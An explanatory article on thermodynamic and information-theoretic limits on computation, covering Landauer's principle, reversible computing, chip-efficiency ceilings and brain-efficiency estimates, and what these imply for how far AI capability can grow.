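# Thermodynamic and Entropy Arguments About Limits on Advanced AI

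## What entropy and energy have to do with computing

Thermodynamics is the physics of heat, work and energy, and it sets limits on what any machine can do. Computers and brains both need energy, give off heat and obey the second law of thermodynamics. Some writers conclude from this that advanced AI will be less capable, slower to arrive or less dangerous than many people fear. Others use the same physics to argue that nobody could keep such an AI under control. Most AI safety researchers who have answered these arguments have not found them convincing. The arguments differ a good deal, but they draw on a few ideas: entropy, the second law, and the least heat a computer must release when it discards information.

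### Two kinds of entropy

Thermodynamic entropy measures how many complete microscopic arrangements of a system, called microstates, fit what one knows about it. For example, an enormous number of arrangements of the molecules in a litre of air would give the same temperature and pressure readings. If W microstates fit the readings and all are equally likely, the entropy is S = k ln W, where ln is the natural logarithm and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Because of the logarithm, entropies add, so two identical boxes of gas, which have W × W joint microstates, have twice the entropy of one.

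In 1948 Claude Shannon, who was studying communication, defined a quantity of the same form for messages. If a message can take several values with probabilities p1, p2 and so on, its Shannon entropy is H = −Σ p log2 p, the average uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads three times in four has 0.81 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. *Information theory in molecular biology* points out that the entropy usually depends on the observer, since somebody who has already seen how the coin landed has no uncertainty left.

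When the probabilities in Shannon's formula are those of a system's microstates, the two entropies differ only by a constant factor, S = k ln 2 × H, so one bit corresponds to 9.6 × 10^-24 joules per kelvin. Fisher and Hong (2025), in *Thermodynamic Entropy as Information*, showed this for condensed matter. They wrote a compression algorithm that finds the fewest bits needed to describe a microstate at finite precision, ran it on simulation data, and recovered the thermodynamic entropy from the bit count. The conversion applies only when the probabilities are those of microstates. A printed page has a Shannon entropy as text, perhaps a few thousand bits, and a thermodynamic entropy as paper and ink that is something like 10^20 times larger, and neither can be calculated from the other.

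### The second law

Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system, one that exchanges neither energy nor matter with anything else, does not decrease. For very small systems the law holds only on average, because the entropy of a few molecules can briefly fall by chance.

A system that is not isolated can lose entropy, provided that its surroundings gain at least as much. It usually does this by releasing heat. When heat Q flows into surroundings at temperature T, it raises their entropy by Q/T, so a system that lowers its own entropy by ΔS this way must release at least T × ΔS of heat. Refrigerators and growing plants both do this. So does a gas that is slowly compressed at constant temperature. Its molecules have fewer possible arrangements in the smaller space, and the surroundings gain the entropy that the gas loses. The second law therefore allows order to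 build up in one place, even though it is often summarized as "disorder always increases."

### From Maxwell's demon to Landauer

In the nineteenth century, James Clerk Maxwell imagined a way around the second law of thermodynamics. A tiny creature watches the molecules in two chambers of gas and opens and closes a trapdoor between them, letting fast molecules collect on one side and slow ones on the other. One chamber heats up and the other cools, with no work done, and an engine could run on the temperature difference.

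In 1929, Leo Szilard reduced the puzzle to a box containing a single molecule, held at temperature T. The demon slides a partition into the middle, checks which half holds the molecule, and lets the molecule push the partition slowly towards the empty end against a load. As the volume open to it doubles, the molecule does kT ln 2 of work and draws the same amount of heat from the walls. Then the demon starts again. By learning one bit per cycle, the demon seems to turn heat into work with no other effect, which would break the second law.

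Szilard, and later the physicist Léon Brillouin, attributed the missing entropy increase to measurement. Engineers had a similar hunch about computers. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, recalled in *Zig Zag Path to Understanding* (1994) that in the 1950s it seemed natural to assume that every elementary logic step had to use up about kT of energy. In 1961, he attributed the entropy increase to a different step.

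Landauer's *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* pictures a bit as a particle in a landscape with two valleys, the left one for 0 and the right one for 1. If a machine has to set the bit to 1 and we know the particle is on the left, we can push it over the hill and recover all the energy spent as we slow it on the way down. If we know it is already on the right, we do nothing. These are two different routines, but a computer applies the same operation whatever the data. Without friction, no single push can bring the particle to rest on the right from both starting points, because that motion, run backwards in time, would have one beginning and two possible endings, which deterministic mechanics rules out. The operation therefore needs friction, which produces heat.

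The amount follows from counting states:

1. Before the reset, the bit is equally likely to be in either of two states. Its entropy is k ln 2.
2. After the reset, only one state is possible. Its entropy is k ln 1, which is zero.
3. By the second law, the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2.
4. Surroundings at temperature T gain Q/T from heat Q, so Q must be at least kT ln 2.

This is the Landauer limit. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, it is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, or 0.018 electronvolts. One joule is enough for about 3.5 × 10^20 erasures. This figure assumes random bits. Landauer noted that the minimum is lower for data that follow a pattern, but only if the reset procedure is tailored to that pattern.

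The same result explains why the demon doesn't violate the second law. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, argued that a demon can in principle measure without dissipating anything, but that each cycle leaves it with a record, left or right, which it has to clear before it can start over. Clearing the record takes kT ln 2 of work, exactly the amount gained. Bennett's *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (2011) also considers a demon that runs a "left" or a "right" subroutine, each of which resets the memory from a known value. He argues that this fails too, because both subroutines end by jumping to the same line of the program, which merges two states into one and so takes as much work as an explicit erasure.

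### Computing without erasing

If only discarding information has an unavoidable cost, the obvious question is how much of it a computation needs to discard. Take an AND gate, which puts out 1 when both of its inputs are 1 and otherwise puts out 0. Someone who sees a 0 cannot tell which of three input pairs produced it. With random inputs, 2 bits go in and 0.81 bits come out, so the gate loses 1.19 bits and must release at least 0.82 kT. (A three-bit device that Landauer worked through loses the same amount. He printed the minimum as 1.18 kT, which is the figure in bits without the conversion.)

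A gate with three wires, p, q and r, can compute AND without losing information. It leaves p and q unchanged and flips r if p and q are both 1. When r starts at 0, it ends up holding p AND q.

| Inputs p, q | AND gate: output | Reversible gate: p, q, r after the step (r starts at 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Every row on the right is different, so the output always identifies the input. Applying the gate a second time restores the original state. Landauer described this gate in his 1961 paper and thought it would not help. Each AND needs a fresh zero and leaves extra bits behind, so a long program fills the memory with leftover bits that eventually have to be cleared.

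Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, showed that a machine can clear its clutter without erasing anything, because the computation determines every bit of it. The machine runs forwards while keeping a history of its steps, copies the answer onto a blank register, and then runs backwards, undoing each step until the history is blank again. Only the input and the answer remain. In his later notes, Bennett adds that the reversible version need not take much more time or memory than the original. Landauer came to agree, and in *Information is Physical* (1991) he stated that a computer has no unavoidable energy requirement per step.

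However, for a machine exposed to thermal noise, the energy dissipated per step approaches zero only as the machine runs more and more slowly. Some laboratory evidence still supports the principle. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment in which moving charge across a resistor, without erasing known information, dissipated much less than kT ln 2. Ordinary chips discard information at every step, so the Landauer limit applies to them, though they still dissipate far more energy than that minimum.

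### Measuring the limit

The limit was not tested for fifty years, until a group in Lyon did so in 2012 with a glass bead in a laser trap. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015), their fuller account, reports that the heat per erasure tended towards 0.72 kT as they slowed the process down, compared with a predicted 0.69 kT.

The test in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer, 2014) is cleaner because it includes a control. The experimenters tracked a fluorescent particle, 200 nanometres across, drifting in water. Every 10 milliseconds a computer read its position from a camera image and applied voltages that mimicked the forces of a landscape with two valleys, 5 micrometres apart, separated by a barrier of 13 kT. To erase, they lowered the barrier, tilted the landscape towards one valley, raised the barrier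 and removed the tilt, so the particle ended up in the chosen valley wherever it had begun. In the control they did everything except tilt, so the particle could finish in either valley and no information was lost. When they extrapolated to very slow cycles, erasure took 0.71 ± 0.03 kT of work and the control took 0.05 ± 0.03 kT.

Individual cycles sometimes fell below the limit, which applies to the average over many cycles. The team counted only the work done on the particle, not the far greater energy used by the camera, computer and lighting.

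Erasing a bit faster takes more energy. Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, stored a bit in the position of a tiny vibrating lever and found that, for slow erasures, the excess energy above the limit is inversely proportional to the duration. By their fit, an erasure lasting ten of the lever's oscillations (about 9 milliseconds) takes roughly 1.1 kT, about 60% above the limit. In a sense, an erasure can also take less energy than the limit. Dago and Bellon (2026), in *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath*, used only 78% of it by delaying the moment at which a feedback circuit switched the lever between valleys. They do not claim to have broken the second law. The circuit holds information about which valley the lever came from, which makes it a small Maxwell's demon, and the bound still holds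 when that information is counted.

### Norton's objection

John Norton, a philosopher of physics at the University of Pittsburgh, has argued for years that the usual proofs are unsound. In *Too Good to Be True* (2026), he objects to the step that gives a random bit an entropy of k ln 2. A gas molecule wanders through the states that W counts, but a stored bit must stay in one state to be useful as memory, and the probability of one half describes only someone's ignorance of which state that is. On this view, the entropy arises during erasure, when the barrier comes down and the particle starts to wander.

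In a 2019 letter to the journal Inference, Andrew Jordan and Sreenath Manikandan agreed that lowering the barrier is the irreversible step. They argued that erasing data without consulting it requires such a dissipative process. Norton replied that this was a guess about all possible devices, based on how present computers work.

Wayne Myrvold, another philosopher of physics, concedes that the literature is "a bit of a mess" but thinks the bound survives. In *A Simple Derivation of the Landauer Bound* (2024), he proves that if one procedure takes two distinguishable states to the same final state, with average dissipations D1 and D2, then e^(−D1/kT) + e^(−D2/kT) cannot exceed 1. One dissipation can be small only if the other is large, and if they are equal, each must be at least kT ln 2. The inequality contains no probability for the stored data, so the complaint about ignorance does not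 seem to apply to it. Norton himself arrives at k ln 2 for ordinary memories whose two states have equal entropy.

His objection about thermal noise is more serious. Any step on a molecular scale can slip backwards, and making it likely to complete requires creating entropy of k ln(P), where P is the odds of success. Myrvold and Norton (2023) calculate in a joint note, *On Norton's "…Shook…" and Myrvold's "Shakin'…"*, that odds of 20 to 1 require about 3k per step. By the same formula, odds of a billion to one would require about 21k. They agree that their results are compatible, because Myrvold leaves out the machinery that drives the process, while Norton counts everything.

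If Norton is right, the true minimum is higher than Landauer's. Creating 3k of entropy per step at 300 kelvin means dissipating about 1.2 × 10^-20 joules, roughly four times the Landauer limit, and this would apply to reversible gates too. His argument therefore challenges Bennett's claim that the energy dissipated per step can go to zero, and that dispute is still open.

### Three questions for any argument from physics

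Anyone who argues from this physics to a limit on AI has to answer three questions.

Thermodynamic limits apply only to certain kinds of system. The Landauer limit applies to machines that discard information, and the rule that entropy cannot decrease applies to isolated systems. Neither the Earth nor a data centre with a power line and a cooling plant is isolated.

The closer hardware already is to the minimum of 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per erased bit, the more that minimum matters for the next few decades. If hardware can still improve by many orders of magnitude before reaching it, the minimum matters little over that period.

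A limit on operations per joule does not by itself limit what those operations can achieve. Dangerous tasks such as planning a cyberattack or designing a pathogen take a finite amount of computation, and the limit matters for safety only if that computation would require more energy than an AI could obtain.

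## How far computers are from the physical limits

The simplest argument from physics for a limit on AI is that physics caps how much any machine can compute, and AI is computation, so physics caps AI. *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, makes this its main point and applies it to any future superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

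Hardly anyone disputes that physics limits computation, and these limits rule out some simple models of self-improving AI in which capability becomes infinite at a definite date. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) shows that this happens whenever capability I grows at a rate of at least a × I^p, where a is positive and p is greater than 1. The paper then uses the Landauer limit, along with limits on memory and communication, to cap the growth rate. If the cap is tight enough, capability stays finite, though its ceiling can still be very high.

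### The outermost bounds

In 1962 Hans-Joachim Bremermann combined Einstein's E = mc² with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle and concluded that no computer can process more than about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram of its mass. This limit is c²/h, where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. Critics have since objected that, among other problems, his derivation misreads the uncertainty relation between energy and time.

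In 1998, Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved a limit on how fast a computer can run with a given amount of energy. A computer works by moving from one physical state to another that is distinguishable from it. Their theorem says that a quantum system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, needs at least πħ/(2E) seconds to do this, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The system can therefore make at most 2E/(πħ) such moves per second, or about 6 × 10^33 for each joule of that energy. Physicists have since described quantum algorithms that avoid this bound, using arbitrarily little energy and time per elementary step.

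In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd applied the theorem to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. He calculated that its mass is equivalent to 9 × 10^16 joules, which allows 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, exactly four times Bremermann's figure. Splitting the energy among many processors doesn't change the total, because each one runs proportionately slower.

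No one could build anything like this. All of the laptop's mass would have to be available as energy for computing, so its matter would be at hundreds of millions of degrees and would have to be completely controlled and insulated from everything else. In a real computer, nearly all the energy is in the mass of its particles and unavailable for computing, and each bit uses a vast number of electrons. A leading AI chip of 2026 performs about 2 × 10^16 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Even if each of those counts as a thousand elementary steps, the chip falls short of Lloyd's bound by a factor of more than 10^30.

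A machine holds the Margolus–Levitin energy and need not turn any of it into heat, so the bound limits the machine's speed but sets no minimum on its electricity use. Ordinary chips run far below this speed limit. A bit holding only the Landauer energy could flip in 0.06 picoseconds, while a present-day transistor takes roughly 100. Heat is the more relevant limit for AI in this century.

### From the Landauer limit to operations per joule

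The best-known attempt to turn the Landauer limit into a ceiling for AI is Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill. They call it a rough research note. It measures chips in FLOP per joule, where a FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers. The calculation has four steps:

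1. At room temperature, one joule pays for about 3 × 10^20 bit erasures.
2. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two of them and puts out one, so it discards 8 bits. Allowing a little for intermediate results, call it 10.
3. Dividing gives a ceiling of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule.
4. Chips in early 2025 managed about 10^13, which leaves a gap of about 3 million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

The same calculation can be repeated for Rubin, the data-centre chip that NVIDIA launched in January 2026 for delivery later that year. According to NVIDIA, a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips has a peak rate of 7 × 10^20 8-bit operations per second, which is 7 × 10^12 per joule. The gap is then a factor of about 4 million, or 6.6 orders of magnitude. It has not widened since 2025; 10^13 operations per joule was a generous round figure for 8-bit arithmetic at the time.

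Cooling a chip would not reduce the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit. The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so a chip at 30 kelvin could erase a bit with a tenth of the energy needed at 300 kelvin. But even a perfect refrigerator would use nine times that smaller amount to move the heat to surroundings at 300 kelvin, so the total would be the same as for a chip running at 300 kelvin.

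The figure of 10 erasures per operation looks too low for any chip built from ordinary logic gates. A standard circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers contains 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders. Each AND gate discards 1.19 bits, so together they discard about 19, and the adders discard perhaps another ten. By Forethought's reasoning, a 4-bit operation should discard only about five bits. A circuit could be designed to avoid some of the extra erasures, but it would have to be partly reversible.

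Reliability takes still more energy, because a bit protected by only the Landauer energy would constantly flip at random. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) put the minimum energy for a dependable transistor switch at between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules, roughly 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit. Norton's formula for thermal noise gives about 9 × 10^-20 joules for billion-to-one odds of success, which is within that range. Together, both corrections shrink the gap from more than six orders of magnitude to between three and five. Reversible computing would widen it again by lowering the minimum energy.

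### Adding software and energy

Forethought investigated how far an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid growth in AI capability driven by AI improving AI, could go before reaching physical limits. It measured this in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, so halving the computation that software needs counts the same as doubling the hardware.

| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude | Running total |
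|---|---|---|
| Software | about 12 (range 9 to 15) | 12 |
| Chip technology, up to the Landauer limit | about 6 | 18 |
| Chip production, using solar energy that reaches the Earth | about 5 | 23 |
| Chip production, using the whole output of the sun | about 9 more | 32 |

Forethought bases its software figure on human learning. It estimates that a lifetime of human learning takes 10^24 FLOP, though this number depends on how one counts the brain's computation. It also assumes that GPT-6, which did not exist at the time, would take 10^29 FLOP to train. If the two kinds of computation are equally useful, AI training is 5 orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. But people spend little of their lives studying, and evolution is unlikely to have found the best learning algorithm. For reasons such as these, Forethought adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude and takes the midpoint.

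The production figure is based on electricity use. AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and that share could grow about 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy available to the economy by a factor of around 3,000. Multiplying these two factors gives about 300,000.

Software is the largest and weakest part of the estimate. The first 5 orders of magnitude depend on a guess about a future model's training budget, and a smaller guess would give a smaller limit. The other 4 to 10 are a judgement about how far the brain is from ideal, which nobody has a good way to check. The production figure leaves out the problems of building that many chips and removing their heat.

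Still, computers would have a lot of room to improve even if the estimate is much too high. If software gains are at the bottom of their range, 9 orders of magnitude, chip technology adds only 3, and energy use doesn't grow, effective compute could still increase by 12 orders of magnitude, or a trillionfold. To show that physics will be the binding constraint in the near future, a critic would need to show that nearly all of the estimate's numbers are too high.

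AI may not get anywhere near the limits. Forethought's estimate sets human constraints aside, and Forethought says that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before physics does. The estimate also doesn't cover how quickly efficiency could improve. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) put the historical rate of improvement in chip efficiency at a doubling every two years. At that rate, an improvement of 6.5 orders of magnitude would take more than 40 years.

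### The limits of present chip technology

Engineers may run into trouble much sooner. Almost all processors today use CMOS, a technology that represents bits as electric charge on tiny transistors. Every time a transistor or wire changes state, it charges or discharges, and most of the energy involved becomes heat. Ho and his co-authors, all from the research group Epoch, asked how energy-efficient such chips could become if designers optimized for nothing else.

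Their model adds two costs. The first is the energy per transistor switch multiplied by the number of switches per operation, which they take to be between 30 and 3,000. The other is the interconnect, the wiring that carries signals between the parts of a chip. Charging it takes an energy of

C × L × N × V²

per operation, where C is the capacitance per metre of wire, L the average length of a wire, N the number of wires charged and V the voltage. Each of these is hard to reduce. Capacitance per metre has stayed near the same value for well over a decade. Wires can shrink only as far as transistors do. Voltage counts twice over because of the square, but at very low voltages a transistor can no longer tell on from off reliably, so the model stops at 0.1 volts, compared with about 0.7 today. They also considered current that leaks through idle transistors and found that it would hardly matter.

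Ho and colleagues drew values at random from the plausible range for each quantity and calculated the ceiling many times. The typical result was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, uncertain by about a factor of five either way. They compared this with the H100, NVIDIA's leading chip at the time. The energy for a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so the ceiling for 16-bit operations is 16 times lower, at 2.9 × 10^14 per joule. The H100 reached 1.4 × 10^12, which left room for a 207-fold improvement.

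Three years later, most of that room for improvement remains. Rubin's specifications imply 1.6 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule, about 180 times below the ceiling for that precision, and 1.4 × 10^13 4-bit operations per joule, about 340 times below. The gap is larger at 4 bits because Rubin's 4-bit circuits are only about 9 times as efficient as its 16-bit ones, compared with 16 times under the square rule. These figures are for a whole data centre, so they slightly understate the chip's efficiency.

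| Ceiling | Operations per joule | Rubin at the same precision | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMOS, transistors and wires (Ho and colleagues) | 4.7 × 10^15 (4-bit) | 1.4 × 10^13 | 340-fold |
| CMOS, transistors only (Ho and colleagues) | 1.9 × 10^16 (4-bit) | 1.4 × 10^13 | 1,400-fold |
| Landauer limit at 10 erasures per operation (Forethought) | 3 × 10^19 (8-bit) | 7 × 10^12 | 4 million-fold |

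Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that AI hardware is still improving by roughly 40% a year. At that pace, chips would reach the CMOS ceiling in the early 2040s. An older model, Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, predicted that graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most AI runs, would stop getting faster between 2027 and 2035, because transistors cannot shrink much below the size of a few atoms.

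The ceiling applies only to CMOS as Ho and his co-authors define it, which excludes analogue computing, reversible logic, optical wiring and chips that compute inside their memory. Optical wiring is already starting to appear outside the processor. Wccftech reports that an NVIDIA network switch with optical connections built into the chip package is in full production, but the switch links machines across a data centre and doesn't change the wiring inside a processor.

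Buyers may care less about energy use than about the price of hardware. In 2023 an H100 GPU sold for about $30,000, and running it at full load for five years used about $3,000 of electricity. Energy efficiency would become the main constraint on cost only if hardware became much cheaper while electricity did not.

### Dettmers and Fu on whether chips have stalled

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, is well known for methods that let AI models run on low-precision numbers. He thinks the limit is much closer. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he complains that people who write about superintelligence treat computation as abstract and forget that it is physical.

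His argument starts with the difficulty of moving data. A chip has to bring numbers from memory to the circuits that work on them, and as transistors shrink, arithmetic becomes more efficient faster than data movement does. Large memories are slow because parts of them are far from those circuits. He says it would be easy to build a chip with enormous arithmetic power, but memory could not supply it with data fast enough.

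The energy figures support Dettmers. Ho and his co-authors list about 150 femtojoules for a 16-bit operation and about 5,000 femtojoules for fetching a single bit from external memory, so fetching a 16-bit number takes over 500 times as much energy as operating on it. The ratio is between 1,200 and 2,400 in a table that the computer architect John Hennessy used in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* (2026). Dettmers overstates slightly when he says that the cost of movement grows with the square of the distance. The delay along a bare wire does grow that way, but the energy grows only in proportion to length.

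Designers can keep data closer to the arithmetic, but Dettmers describes a trade-off in which faster memory holds less. The Groq 3, a chip in NVIDIA's 2026 range, reads its built-in memory at 150 terabytes per second but has room for only 500 megabytes. Rubin has 288 gigabytes of memory and reads it at 22 terabytes per second.

He then argues that GPUs have stopped improving in any way that matters. By his account, performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and later gains came from features that can be added only once: special circuits for multiplying matrices, faster memory, and the moves from 32-bit numbers to 16, 8 and finally 4 bits. He expects improvements to whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027. He argues that AI progress needs exponentially growing resources, which cheaper chips once provided. Without cheaper chips, he gives scaling "maybe one, maybe two more years". He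 thinks a superintelligence would not help because there is little left to improve.

The price data count against his claim. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips rose by about 49% a year between early 2023 and the end of 2025. It measures performance in bit-operations, which give less weight to low-precision arithmetic, so the switch to lower precision should not account for the whole gain.

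His argument is stronger on energy. If AgentWiki is right that Rubin draws 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, it is at best about 60% more energy-efficient than the H100, a chip about four years older, in 16-bit arithmetic, and about three times as efficient in 8-bit arithmetic. Part of the difference between those gains comes from NVIDIA's choice to devote more of the chip to low-precision arithmetic. Gains from lowering precision will eventually run out, because nobody expects to train large models with less than one bit per number.

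Dettmers's timetable looks doubtful a year later. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing 2.5-fold a year and the computation used to train leading language models is growing 5-fold. Companies have kept scaling by buying more chips and spending more money. This shows that AI progress need not stall when chip progress does, though companies can't keep scaling this way forever and Dettmers could still be right about 2027.

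The larger gap in the argument is its treatment of software. Dettmers himself points to small Chinese companies that reached the frontier with few resources, and warns that better algorithms could turn the big laboratories' hardware into a liability. If so, progress depends less on better chips than the rest of his essay assumes. He also says that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is close to physically optimal. Even if that is true of how it moves data, it doesn't settle how much a model could learn from each operation, which is where Forethought expects most of the improvement.

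Dan Fu, who works on the low-level code that runs AI models on GPUs, replied within a week. His company's summary, Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), gives two main reasons to expect plenty of room for improvement. First, large training runs often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could perform, and running a finished model often uses less than 10%. Second, the models people judge progress by are out of date, because companies trained them on older chips, before the newest clusters of 100,000 or more chips came into use.

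Both points are sound, but the gains are smaller than they seem. Going from 20% to full use would give a fivefold gain in training, which is about one year's growth at the current rate, and it wouldn't change the limits of the chips themselves. Low utilization partly results from the problem Dettmers raises, since arithmetic circuits often sit idle while they wait for data. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis, expects larger gains. He argues in an interview with Sequoia Capital that designing models, code and chips together can turn a series of twofold gains into a 100-fold gain, though this is an industry forecast and not a measurement.

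The two men debated in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast, in the episode *The End of GPU Scaling?*, and ended up in closer agreement than the titles of their essays suggest. Both thought that AI agents were already very useful. Dettmers had written a few days earlier that agents should produce more than 90% of code and text. His definition of AGI (artificial general intelligence) includes physical work, which makes it much harder to reach. Someone could accept all his claims about chips and still worry about what software agents might do.

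### Reversible and thermodynamic hardware

Circuits can reuse some of the switching energy that the ceilings for ordinary chips assume is lost. Charging a wire abruptly to voltage V wastes ½CV², where C is now the capacitance of the whole wire. If the voltage instead rises gradually over a time T, the loss is roughly CV² × RC/T, where R is the resistance, so taking ten times as long wastes a tenth as much. The circuit can then return the stored energy to the supply and use it again. Engineers call this adiabatic switching, and with reversible logic it could in principle take a chip below the Landauer limit.

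Reversible computing saves energy by running chips more slowly. If a chip runs ten times slower, a buyer needs ten of them to do the work of one at full speed. At 2023 prices, that would have meant spending an extra $270,000 on H100s to save less than $3,000 of electricity. Reversible computing therefore makes commercial sense only where chips are cheap or power and cooling are very scarce.

Michael Frank, who worked on the idea for many years, including at Sandia National Laboratories, is now at Vaire Computing, a start-up that wants to sell such chips. In 2025 Vaire reported that its first test chip, Ice River, had recovered some of its switching energy. The net saving was less than twofold, on small test circuits. Vaire has also said that its approach could eventually be about 4,000 times as efficient as conventional chips, which would be well past the CMOS ceiling. That is a long-range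 projection, far beyond what the test chip achieved.

Extropic, another start-up, builds what it calls thermodynamic hardware. Ordinary chips suppress thermal noise and then use many operations to generate random numbers. Extropic's circuits use the noise itself to draw random samples, which some AI models need in large numbers. In a 2025 paper, its researchers estimated that such a machine could match a GPU on a simple image-generation test using about 1/10,000 of the energy. The estimate comes from an analysis of a proposed design, and the test is tiny by current AI standards. The chips are not reversible, so the Landauer limit still applies to them. Any saving would come from needing fewer operations for the same result, and nobody has yet shown that this works for a large language model.

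## Is the human brain already close to the limit?

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly a hundredth of what one Rubin chip draws. Two writers on AI have estimated how close the brain comes to the physical limits, and their estimates differ by a factor of about 50,000.

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects advanced AI to kill everyone. In his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he wrote that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit for its temperature. Jacob Cannell, a programmer who writes about neuroscience and AI, thinks the true factor is about ten. He disputed Yudkowsky's figure in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) while arguing against the idea that an AI could rapidly improve itself far beyond human level, though the physics can be judged separately from that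 conclusion.

Yudkowsky based his claim on how nerves carry signals. A nerve cell fires by letting ions (charged atoms) flow through its membrane. Before it can fire again, it has to pump thousands of them back across each stretch of fibre. He contrasted this with ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's main fuel molecule, which may be close to 100% efficient. That enzyme has had over 1.5 billion years to evolve, much longer than large brains have had. The passage contains no calculation of the half-million figure.

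### What 20 watts could pay for

At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the Landauer limit is 3.0 × 10^-21 joules per bit erased, so the brain's 20 watts could power at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures per second. The brain has around 2 × 10^14 synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell passes signals to another, so each synapse could have about 30 million erasures per second. Cannell estimates that a synapse handles a signal only once every two seconds on average, which allows almost 70 million erasures per signal.

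Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used this calculation in a 2020 report on the computing power needed to match the brain. He rounded the total up to 10^22 erasures per second. If a computer needs no more than one FLOP to replace what the brain does per bit erased, then 10^22 FLOP/s would be enough. He asked several physicists whether the reasoning was sound.

Jess Riedel of NTT Research accepted the bound but thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation was near Landauer's limit. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020*, he pointed out that most of what happens in brain cells, such as maintenance, produces entropy without computing anything. Some biological systems use billions of molecules to communicate about 5 bits. Engineers have not built a useful computer that gets near the limit, and he thought it reasonable to guess that evolution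 hadn't either.

David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute had more doubts about the method. The Landauer limit applies to the drop in entropy at each step of a calculation, but the brain constantly takes in new information and its total entropy hardly changes. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), he thought the simple version was acceptable as a back-of-the-envelope bound, but that a rigorous one would need a large research project. He expected the bound to be a substantial overestimate, because a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along a fibre. Ribosomes, which build proteins in cells, come within about two orders of magnitude of the limit. He expected neurons to do much worse, but said he didn't know.

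Jared Kaplan, then a physicist at Johns Hopkins University and later a co-founder of Anthropic, was the most dismissive. He thought the brain's real computation was almost certainly many orders of magnitude below the bound. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020), he compared the method to using the world's population to cap the number of fraudulent votes in a US presidential election. Neurons would have to do a huge amount of hidden internal computation to get near the bound. Kaplan found that implausible, partly because animals with very few neurons have neurons much like ours.

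All three agreed that the brain is far from the Landauer limit, the limit most physicists would think of when someone mentions a thermodynamic limit on computation. These were informed expectations, and none of the three had measured anything.

### Cannell's higher minimum

Cannell (2022), in *Brain Efficiency*, argued that kT ln 2 is too low a minimum for any computer that has to work reliably, and proposed a minimum with three parts.

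Cannell starts with the energy needed to switch a bit reliably. Thermal noise can flip a bit with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy that separates its two states, measured in electronvolts (1 eV is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules). By this formula, the error rate is about 2% at 0.1 eV and about 10^-17 at 1 eV. Cannell gives 10^-25 for 1 eV, but that rate would take about 1.5 eV. He therefore takes 1 eV, about 55 times the Landauer limit, as the energy of a reliable switch, which is within the range Ho and colleagues gave for transistors.

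Cannell then adds the energy used by wiring. He models a wire or nerve fibre as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, which is roughly the quantum wavelength of an electron at these energies. He assumes that a signal uses the bit energy again in every tile. A bit then loses 0.1 to 1 eV per nanometre, or very roughly 10 to 100 femtojoules per millimetre, which is about what real chips lose. His figures for the brain imply about a million kilometres of fibre carrying an average of 10 bits per second. That takes about 1 watt, or 0.1 watts if the brain tolerates more errors.

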